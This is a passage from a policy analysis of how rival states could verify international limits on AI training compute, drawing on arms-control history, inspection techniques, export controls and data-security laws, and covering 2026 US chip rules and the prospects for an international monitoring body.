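Access also has an upper limit, because beyond some level of τ the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. If that limit were 50%, the two states could reach an agreement when G was 60 but not when it was 80. Without the trade-off, there would be no upper limit, and states in the model could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

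Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest that the secrets states protect are often weaknesses. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspecting it could have helped a coup. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing its promise of protection if it learned this.

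A government that planned to cheat would also complain about spies, so public objections are weak evidence that the fear is real. Private records, including British cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with senior officials, are more convincing because they were not meant for a foreign audience.

Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by entering the sites and telling the rivals only whether each had complied. This is the best security argument for an international compute monitor over mutual inspections by the United States and China. Both governments would have to trust its staff to report violations and keep everything else secret. Iraq had reason to doubt that UNSCOM would keep its secrets, because American intelligence reportedly penetrated it. The MIRI draft treaty gives up the secrecy advantage of a third party by sharing everything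 with the United States and China.

### What a mixed cluster gives away

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
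| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

An enrichment plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States let them in because the plant contains few secrets about anything else. Satellites became much harder to control in the 1970s, when they gained many military and commercial uses. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless.

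Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems and think attempts to control it will fail. This is a forecast, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They also exclude components such as microprocessors, so their data include nothing comparable to a limit on chips.

If a training limit covered every run above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would not need to know whether a run was civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the interwar years, when governments could have banned all mechanised vehicles so that inspectors would not have to tell military ones from civilian ones. This would have badly damaged the civilian economy. A training limit would also harm civilian uses of AI, since it would block useful models along with dangerous ones.

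Even under such a limit, inspectors would be checking computers that many customers share. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 H100s at one site and rents 60,000 to ordinary businesses, 25,000 to an AI developer and 15,000 to an intelligence agency.

| Record | Use in checking compliance | What else an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Total computing capacity | Spare capacity, failure rates and which buildings an enemy should attack |
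| Power readings | How hard the chips worked | When the agency is unusually busy and when the developer finishes a training run |
| Workload records | What the chips ran | Model designs, training methods and perhaps the agency's targets |

The damage depends on how detailed the records are. The site draws roughly 100 megawatts. If the agency's chips use a third of their full-load power when idle, switching them all to full load adds 10 megawatts. An hourly reading would show the change, and a foreign government could compare its timing with that of a military operation. But a 12-hour surge would add less than 0.2% to the site's monthly electricity use, so a monthly total would hide it.

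Monthly totals are enough only if the training limit is high, however, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could easily fall within the measurement error. If states choose a lower limit, they will have to hand over more detailed records and expose more secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

No monitoring system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious events.

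The United States originally asked for 20 inspections a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces this figure to a plan to check a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later considered 8 to 10 sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. In February 1963 the United States asked for 7 and the Soviet Union said it might accept 2 or 3, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

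The original American plan implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If ten of them had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen events at random, 20 inspections would have had a 90% chance of including at least one test, seven a 53% chance, and three a 27% chance. Inspectors could have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events. Whether a given chance is high enough depends on how much a government fears a few undetected tests and how much it wants the treaty.

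The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue nuclear testing, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, thought the country would be at greater risk without a treaty. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Daley reasonably concludes that both governments' figures were political judgements, and recommends that anyone designing limits on AI study the episode.

Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. Dean had spoken to a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

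The gap later narrowed. In April 1963 the Western governments reportedly offered about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). Khrushchev still refused, and in July he withdrew his own offer. He had long maintained that more than three inspections would be spying. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as Burr and Montford note. If that was his main worry, even one inspection could have done harm, and a compromise at five would not have helped much.

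The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal and required no inspections. Governments negotiating over AI might make a similar bargain, limiting only what satellites and intelligence agencies can already observe. Such a treaty could limit the construction of very large data centres, but not what happens inside them.

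### Covers, gates and separate sites

The most established remedy is managed access, in which the host hides secrets that are irrelevant to compliance. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

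In a data centre, the operator could switch off the screens and cover the racks except for the chips' serial numbers. This would protect the layout of the cluster and the names of its customers. Inspectors would choose the racks to check at random, so that the operator could not prepare a few harmless ones in advance. Managed access is ready to use for counting chips, but it is much less useful for checking what they computed, because that evidence is what the operator most wants to hide. It has also had little testing in hostile conditions, because governments have been reluctant to request challenge inspections.

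Inspectors can instead stay outside and monitor what passes through the gate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived at the Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years to do this. The United States had first proposed inspecting missile facilities at any time and place. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually realised they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories.

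The factory at Votkinsk assembled a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but part of it closely resembled a missile the treaty banned. The Americans measured vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile and could open a small number of canisters each year. They also installed an X-ray machine to examine part of each missile without revealing the rest of its design. In March 1990 the two sides were still arguing about how to operate the machine, and the factory sent out several missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them. The two sides settled the procedures soon afterward.

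Perimeter monitoring is a mature way to track hardware and would suit a chip registry well. Guards and cameras at the exits could confirm that chips entered a data centre and never left, without the operator showing anyone its code. The method is almost untried for verifying computation, and inspectors at the gate would not know whether the chips had trained a forbidden model. Unlike a missile, which has to leave the factory before an army can use it, a finished model can leave a data centre through a cable or serve users from inside.

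In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels, saying that it wanted to protect its own design. Some outsiders suspected that it was hiding where the technology had come from. The IAEA wanted to see more, and later that year the two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and connections around the centrifuges but not the machines themselves. The IAEA could still check whether any uranium was missing and how highly Brazil had enriched it by measuring what went in and came out.

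An operator could similarly cover its racks and let inspectors measure the electricity, cooling and network traffic. This would hide the hardware's design, but the measurements would be much less informative than those at Resende. Uranium that goes into a centrifuge comes out again, and inspectors can then measure its enrichment. A cluster, by contrast, turns electricity into heat whether it is training a permitted model or a banned one. The covers and meters are already available, but there is no reliable way to interpret the readings.

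A simpler option is to move military and intelligence work to sites that inspectors never enter. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. They defend excluding the bases, arguing that the United States might have used information about them to choose targets and that Iran would not have accepted the risk.

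Separate sites protect the most sensitive work and need no new technology. But a government could secretly train a banned model at one of them, so the treaty would have to restrict their size. A military site with 10,000 H100s might be tolerable under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because it would need most of a year to reach that limit, but it would make a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP almost meaningless. Governments would also have to stop using commercial clusters for secret work, which would be expensive, and an enemy could use the list of exempt sites to locate that work. How broadly governments could define military use is a separate legal problem.

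### Devices that both sides trust

Rival governments might allow more detailed measurements if the equipment displayed only a conclusion. Nuclear researchers have worked on such equipment for decades, though no treaty has used it. British and Norwegian teams built a prototype that measured radiation from a container and showed a green or red light, but not the data that could reveal a warhead's design.

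For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and network monitors that could report remotely and detect tampering. These devices could not observe the content of the computation, so they would keep it private but could not confirm it. A neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded could repeat some of the declared work and compare the results, but an operator would still have to put its secrets into a building that its rival had helped to construct.

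A more ambitious design would place a secure processor next to each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart explain that it could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched. An enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone opened it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in 2025, the Advisory Board found that estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

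The host would worry that such a device secretly transmitted its data, and the inspectors would worry that the host had programmed it to approve everything. Both sides could help design it and then check copies at random. Suppose they make 20 copies, and the inspectors choose ten to dismantle while the host installs the others. If the host has altered five, the chance that the inspectors find none of them is less than 2%. If it has altered only one, the chance is 50%. Random checks are effective against widespread tampering but leave considerable doubt if a single altered device is enough to hide a violation. They also work only if experts can recognise an alteration, which is difficult in a modern chip.

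### Proofs that disclose only yes or no

Inspectors could use cryptography to check a statement about compute use without seeing the data behind it. Before or during training, the operator would give inspectors a hash of its records, so that it could not change the records later without detection. The operator would then compute a zero-knowledge proof that the records satisfied an agreed rule, such as a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could verify the proof with a small computer and would learn only that the records satisfied the rule.

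The mathematics is well established and offers the strongest protection of any of these remedies. It is difficult to apply to AI because computing a proof takes far more computation than the work being proved. Even if the proof took only a hundred times as much, proving a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require 10²⁸ FLOP. Researchers have produced proofs for relatively small models, and operators could reduce the computation by proving a random selection of steps. Proofs of complete frontier training runs are still far from practical.

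A valid proof also covers only the records the operator supplied. An operator that ran a forbidden model on other chips could still produce a valid proof about the permitted one. Inspectors would need the registry, power meters or secure processors to confirm that the records covered all the chips.

Confidential computing can also run an agreed test on private data, and it is available now and much cheaper. But both sides would have to trust the chip's security features, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that these would protect secrets from every state.

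Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors are free to choose the questions. They might ask whether a military cluster had used less than half its capacity, then, depending on the answer, less than a quarter or less than three-quarters, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would give the cluster's utilisation to within about 0.1 percentage points. States would have to fix the questions in advance or limit how often inspectors could change them.

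### Does better analysis make the problem worse?

Daley thinks improvements in monitoring can partly cancel themselves out, because the same software that detects a banned training run could reveal secrets in data that looked harmless when a state handed it over. A series of totals might show how often a developer runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model would be ready. They could also store the data and analyse it again ten years later with better software.

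Governments may respond by reporting less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system itself should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley writes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can build such a system for frontier compute and make it work against a hostile state.

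Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They outline a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, and think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI while keeping models, data and code confidential. But they say many of the necessary devices do not exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They therefore agree with Daley on most of the present limitations. The main difference is that they expect engineering to solve much of the problem, whereas Daley expects better analysis to keep creating new leaks.

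Daley's concern is well founded for detailed records. Ten sites that reported their power use every hour would produce 87,600 readings a year, enough for software to find patterns nobody meant to disclose. If each site instead gave a weekly yes or no, they would produce only 520 answers a year, all identical if there were no violations. Even future software could not extract much from those answers. Daley's concern therefore applies least to the most heavily filtered systems, which are also the furthest from being ready.

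Better analysis could also reduce the need for access. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites helped make the first strategic arms agreement of the 1970s possible, because each superpower could count the other's missile launchers without entering its territory. Improved software could help governments find data centres and estimate their size from outside. It would help much less in determining what the chips were computing, the task for which inspectors most need the operator's cooperation.

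States could limit the danger from future software by deleting detailed records soon after checking them, but they would then lose evidence they needed if a whistleblower reported an old violation. As a compromise, they could keep the records in the host's building under two locks, one for each side, and open them only in circumstances specified by the treaty. Neither side could read the records alone, though the host could still refuse to turn its key. Governments would have to decide which risk they preferred, as in 1963.

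### What a filtered inspectorate could become

Filtering inspection data down to yes-or-no answers would probably persuade more states to accept an international monitor, but it would make the monitor less likely to acquire wider authority. Its staff would know little that governments did not, so they would have little of the independence that comes from superior knowledge.

They would also remove data that a monitor could use for new tasks. The test-ban network could contribute to tsunami warnings because measurements of seabed shaking are useful for more than detecting bombs. Confirmation that a data centre has stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP has hardly any use beyond checking compliance. IAEA officials gained influence by combining reports, inspections and outside information to assess whole countries. A compute monitor could attempt this with public sources, but its own devices would add little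 beyond a list of passes and failures.

Functional spillover would also be weaker, because inspectors are less likely to discover that they need new powers if their equipment checks only for what its designers anticipated. If a check failed, however, the staff would need access to find out why, and repeated failures could give them a strong case for more powers. A state with secrets to protect would foresee this and might insist on a veto over any further access.

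The questions will need revision as algorithms improve and developers rely more on inference. Each revision could expose secrets in a new way, so governments would want to examine and approve it. Their experts could not do this every few months for every device in every country, and might gradually leave routine updates to the monitor's engineers. The monitor could then become an authority on approved meters, software and cryptographic keys. It would have some influence over every company that had to install them, even if its inspectors never gained the right to look behind the covers.

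## How does national control of chips, cloud services and data affect integration?

An international body monitoring AI compute would deal with technology that governments already control for their own security. The United States decides where most advanced AI chips may go and, since November 2026, which foreign companies may rent large numbers of them abroad. In June it ordered an American developer to cut off every foreigner from two of its models. Chinese law restricts what companies may tell foreign authorities. These powers let a government withhold the information that such a body would need, but they have also brought some friendly countries closer together.

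### Chips: licences and location rules

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries. The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, and it covers many chips that have never been in the United States. If a foreign factory makes an advanced chip with American technology, the chip generally remains under US rules even after another company builds it into a server abroad (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A server maker in Taiwan may therefore need US permission to supply a customer in Malaysia.

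Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that about 40 countries, along with Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, already needed licences by the autumn of 2026. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials thought dealers there were more likely to divert chips to banned buyers. US-headquartered buyers need no licence in these five countries if the seller files a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate owners, the destination, the product, the quantity and the chips' total performance.

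Location rules limit where a company may put chips it already owns. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have barred a large cloud company with general approval from placing more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and a list of close allies. The company would also have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between certain countries, more than four times the notice in the MIRI draft treaty. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule repealed it. The Diffusion Rule still shows that a government may ask more of its own companies than negotiators would be willing to put in a treaty.

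Licences can also impose obligations on buyers in a rival country. In January 2026 the department set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). For each product, a manufacturer's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States, and the final recipient must screen its remote users.

### Cloud services and models

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. The US Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore, even though selling them the same chips would have required a licence.

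The November rule restricts remote access by regulating how data centres use the chips. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The US rental threshold is therefore suited to the strictest of the proposed training limits, although it has a different purpose.

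The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre in Johor starts renting a large cluster to a Chinese company, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a US licence. Operators who were already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Suppliers must also keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership, and a data centre that refuses to provide enough information counts as a warning sign.

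WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal authority for all of this. The department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A court could conclude that officials asked for the power because they did not have it. If so, the most far-reaching national control on access might not last.

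The rule has practical gaps too. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, none of which would reach the threshold. If it linked them for one training run, their capacity would count together, and the 7,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. But each operator would see only its own part. To close this gap, somebody would have to compare rentals across companies and borders. That is a good functional argument for a central register, although the United States could keep the register itself. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* reports that Chinese companies can also still lease data centres inside the United States, because those chips were never exported.

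A government can also restrict access to a model without restricting hardware. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had to disable both models for every customer that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the method too minor to justify a recall. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

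National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive would have seriously hindered an international inspectorate, because most of its staff would be foreign nationals in any country they visited. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. Read literally, the directive would have stopped the institute's foreign staff from testing them again while the safeguards were in dispute. A treaty would have to exempt inspectors from such orders in advance, because negotiating an exemption during an emergency could take weeks.

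### Data and state secrets

China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives the strictest protection to "core data", which concern national security, the economy's vital sectors or major public interests. Companies generally need an official security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 million yuan, which a large cloud company could easily afford, but the authorities can also suspend its business. Separate rules cover state secrets and military data.

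Suppose an international inspector asks a data centre in Inner Mongolia for a record of what its chips ran last month. It is unclear whether the inspectorate would count as a law enforcement agency under Article 36. But the record might well be important or core data, so the operator would be taking a risk by handing it over without permission.

Cooperation is still possible under the law. Article 36 requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. If China ratified a compute treaty, its officials would have a legal route for approving the inspector's request. They could also delay approval, and in two weeks a large site could finish dozens of runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

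A state can accept strong inspections in a treaty and later weaken them through its own laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the 1998 US law implementing it lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The negotiators of a compute treaty would therefore need to read each other's implementing laws as carefully as the treaty.

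Conflicts between national laws give companies one reason to want an international agreement. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction wherever the data are stored. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement. A cloud company that operates in several jurisdictions may be unable to obey all their laws. If a treaty specified which records inspectors could see and in which building, the company would at least know which law to follow.

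### What a security exemption would remove

A national security exemption puts military, intelligence or security matters outside the reach of an agreement or institution. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

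The EU's Court of Justice can review how governments use these clauses. If a state misuses Article 346, the European Commission can take it directly to the court, which hears such cases in private. In 2020 the court held that EU law applied to a British law requiring telecommunications companies to pass data to intelligence agencies, because it imposed duties on companies. The court said that interception by the state itself would have been a matter for national law. An EU compute inspectorate might similarly be able to check a cloud company that rents chips to an intelligence agency, but not a cluster that the agency runs itself.

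The EU's AI Act excludes systems marketed or used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system that serves both an army and a hospital is still covered. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention has a looser exemption. It does not cover national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities related to protecting their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law.

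The difference in wording could matter a great deal on a shared cluster. In the earlier example of a mixed site with 100,000 H100s, an intelligence agency rents 15,000 and an AI developer rents 25,000. Suppose the developer also has a defence contract.

| What the clause exempts | Chips hidden from inspectors | Time for those chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clusters used exclusively for security | None | – | – |
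| The agency's own work | 15,000 | 193 days | 46 hours |
| All work "related to" national security, including the developer's | 40,000 | 72 days | 17 hours |
| Any site that does some security work | 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |

The narrowest exemption clause looks best for inspectors, but it would encourage the agency to move its work to its own cluster. The treaty would therefore still have to cap the size of exempt sites, which Euratom's defence exclusion does not do.

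Research exemptions could do as much damage to compute monitoring. The AI Act generally does not cover research and development on a model before its release, although developers must notify the Commission when they know a model will pass the training threshold. The Council of Europe convention also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. These exemptions make sense in laws that mainly protect people from finished products. If a compute inspectorate copied them, it would be unable to monitor training runs, which are its main target under most proposals.

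Outside the EU, there may be nobody to decide whether a government has used an exemption honestly. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that it could review Russia's claim of a security exception in a dispute with Ukraine. The United States, however, maintains that each state must judge its own security interests. On that view, each government would decide for itself what an exemption in a compute treaty covered.

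### How control can block a universal body

The monthly reports under the November rule will give the United States some of the information an international chip registry would hold. They cover only some sales and list quantities without serial numbers, but they should show who owns many new chips and which country the chips went to. An international monitor would want this information, but the United States collects it partly to find out how Chinese companies obtain American computing power. It would be reluctant to share the reports with a body to which China belonged, because they could show Chinese buyers which routes American investigators had not noticed.

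China would also have a reason to withhold records. If a Chinese company had 100,000 chips and had smuggled in 10,000 of them, an honest declaration would help American investigators trace the suppliers. The company would therefore have a reason to hide those chips even if it used them only for training the treaty allowed. Inspectors might then mistake evidence of smuggling for evidence of a secret training run. An amnesty for chips bought before the treaty would solve much of this problem, but the United States would have to give up some of its investigations.

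Export controls can work alongside an international inspectorate. In the 1960s the United States handed the IAEA many of the inspections under its nuclear supply agreements. It could do the same with chips by letting an international body check compliance with the conditions it places on sales to China. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would make a similar exchange on a larger scale.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States was willing to let its customers have nuclear power as long as they did not make bombs, and inspectors could confirm that they were complying. The November rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing power away from Chinese companies, with an exception for systems that recommend products or content. Confirming that a Chinese company had trained only permitted models would not achieve that aim. As long as American policy depends more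 on who uses the chips than on what they compute, national controls are more likely to block a universal monitor than to lead to one. The US–China incident channel avoids this conflict because neither side has to reveal its hardware.

### Pax Silica

The same controls give friendly governments reasons to work together. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. The United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. In November 2026 these six countries, joined by Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (VOA, 2026).

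The San Francisco Declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy and computer networks. Its signatories promise to work together against theft and smuggling, and it calls for coordinated action against economic coercion. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in the field.

Pax Silica is a good start for cooperation on tracking chips, but its member governments have promised only to coordinate. VOA describes no arrangement that would let a majority overrule a member, or let a common body fine a company or raise its own revenue. By the tests of integration, Pax Silica has so far widened the range of subjects its members cooperate on, but has not created any authority over those members.

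Members of Pax Silica evidently remain subject to the judgement of American licensing officials. The State Department announced the declaration on Sunday 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department released its rule, which requires licences for chips going to Singapore, one of the signatories. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except in deals involving only preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chip designers headquartered in Israel, a founding member, cannot use one of the rule's two routes to approved status.

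The licences may still make the members' laws more alike. American officials consider a country's export controls, and its cooperation with them, when they review applications. This gives governments that want chips a reason to copy American procedures for checking customers and recording sales. They would adopt American rules, but American officials would still make the decisions instead of a common institution. Moravcsik's theory explains this result well. The United States needs a joint body less than its partners do, so it can get most of the cooperation it wants without creating one.

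### War, rivalry and the European Commission

Two studies of the EU suggest that outside threats can strengthen a common institution much more than this. Heidebrecht examined the European Commission's growing role in digital policy by looking at the EU's rules for online platforms and the digital part of its pandemic recovery fund. He used legislation, position papers, media reports and six interviews.

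The platform rules gave the Commission direct power over the largest companies. Under the Digital Services Act, it supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Under the Digital Markets Act, the maximum fine is 10%, or 20% for repeated violations. Heidebrecht finds clear signs of spillover. National authorities had struggled to enforce the EU's data protection rules, and France and Germany had found their own platform laws limited. The Commission used these failures to argue for central enforcement. Ireland, where several of the companies have their European headquarters, was sceptical.

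The recovery fund fits the theory less well. Member states had to spend at least a fifth of its roughly €670 billion on digital projects, and the Commission gained influence over their plans. But the fund came mainly from a bargain between governments, which became possible when Germany backed France on joint borrowing.

Heidebrecht chose platform regulation partly because spillover was especially likely there. Finding none would have counted strongly against the theory, but finding some is only weak evidence of spillover in less favourable subjects. Four of his six interviewees worked in the European Parliament or had been members of it, and none represented a national government, so the interviews may understate what governments did. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine cannot explain why the Commission proposed the platform rules, because it proposed them in December 2020, more than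 a year before the invasion.

Bora studied the defence industry, using official documents and 15 interviews with Commission and national officials, lobbyists and experts. He argues that the EU has taken on state-like tasks because it competes with states and copies them, a process he calls "isomorphic spillover". The Commission has no treaty powers over defence, so it based its proposals on its powers over research, industry and the economy. The EU first created a defence fund of €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it added €310 million for joint purchases and €500 million for ammunition. In 2025 it agreed on up to €150 billion in defence loans.

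The money grew much faster than the Commission's control over how armies use it. Governments still decide which threats matter and which weapons to buy. Bora illustrates the effect by comparing the European fund with DARPA, the American agency for high-risk military research, which the Commission wanted to imitate. DARPA's managers can choose risky projects and cancel them with little interference, whereas the fund's goals are a compromise among 27 governments. By one estimate from the European Parliament, DARPA spends at least 40 times as much as the fund on disruptive technology.

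Bora chose an extreme case to make the mechanism easy to see. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, but one such case cannot show how often the mechanism works. His account suggests how an EU compute inspectorate might begin. The Commission could propose it as a single-market measure, using the main legal basis of the AI Act, and so avoid asking governments for new powers over security. The inspectors could then enter commercial data centres, but probably not military ones.

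Neither study tested an organisation outside the EU, and their findings probably do not extend far beyond it. The Commission could take advantage of rivalry because it already had expert staff, the right to propose laws and a court to enforce them. Governments could also adopt many of its proposals by majority vote. Pax Silica has nothing comparable. A universal monitor would have a more basic problem, because the United States and China would both be members and their fear of each other would give them a reason to keep it weak. EU governments had a reason to act together because they feared Russia, which is not a member.

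### Host states

Singapore and Malaysia control the land, power supply and police around their data centres, but the United States controls the licences for the chips inside, so neither side can monitor those sites well without the other.

Inspectors who relied only on sales records would look for chips in the wrong country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. The Singaporean government says it tracks the chips in its own data centres and knows how operators use them. If so, it has information that the American reports lack.

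Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has offered to facilitate American checks. Singapore has done so before, working with the United States in June 2025 on an on-site check at Megaspeed, a local data-centre company that investigators in both countries have been examining. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it has officially stated that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade foreign laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore's home affairs ministry says, however, that American investigators gave it little help despite repeated requests (The Straits Times, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

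Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister told operators to follow the American rule on AI chips. He also said they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures are close to what a compute monitor would ask for in a declaration, and Malaysia announced the requirement without a treaty. American pressure can thus produce useful monitoring, but the information goes to national governments rather than an international body.

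The burden is uneven because American cloud companies in these countries can get chips without a licence, while local operators, telephone companies and research institutes that want to own their chips must apply for one. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes an adviser who expects new projects to be delayed by months, partly because lenders want to know when the chips will arrive. The Commerce Department has said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

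Host governments have lost one formal way to vouch for a particular data centre. In 2024 the United States created a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without individual licences. The host government had to give assurances that the technology would be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The November rule abolished the programme, but host governments can still influence licensing decisions by cooperating.

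An international inspectorate could help host states such as Malaysia. If the United States and China both accepted its findings, Malaysia could show each of them the same report instead of letting American officials inspect its Chinese customers. Host states might therefore support a monitor more strongly than the countries that own most of the chips, which is the kind of political spillover Haas described. But Singapore can offer the United States access directly, and the two governments have already begun to discuss practical arrangements. A bilateral deal would be quicker than a treaty, and each host that makes one has less reason to demand an international body.

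## Are today's AI arrangements moving towards an international monitoring body?

As of December 2026, no international arrangement gives outsiders a right to inspect AI compute. The European Commission can examine AI models and fine their developers, but it has no power to enter their data centres. National AI institutes test models that companies choose to share. The United Nations has a scientific panel, but the panel has no investigators. The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The closest thing to a cross-border inspection of chips is an American export-control check, which officials from one government carry out. Singapore helped with one such check at Megaspeed.

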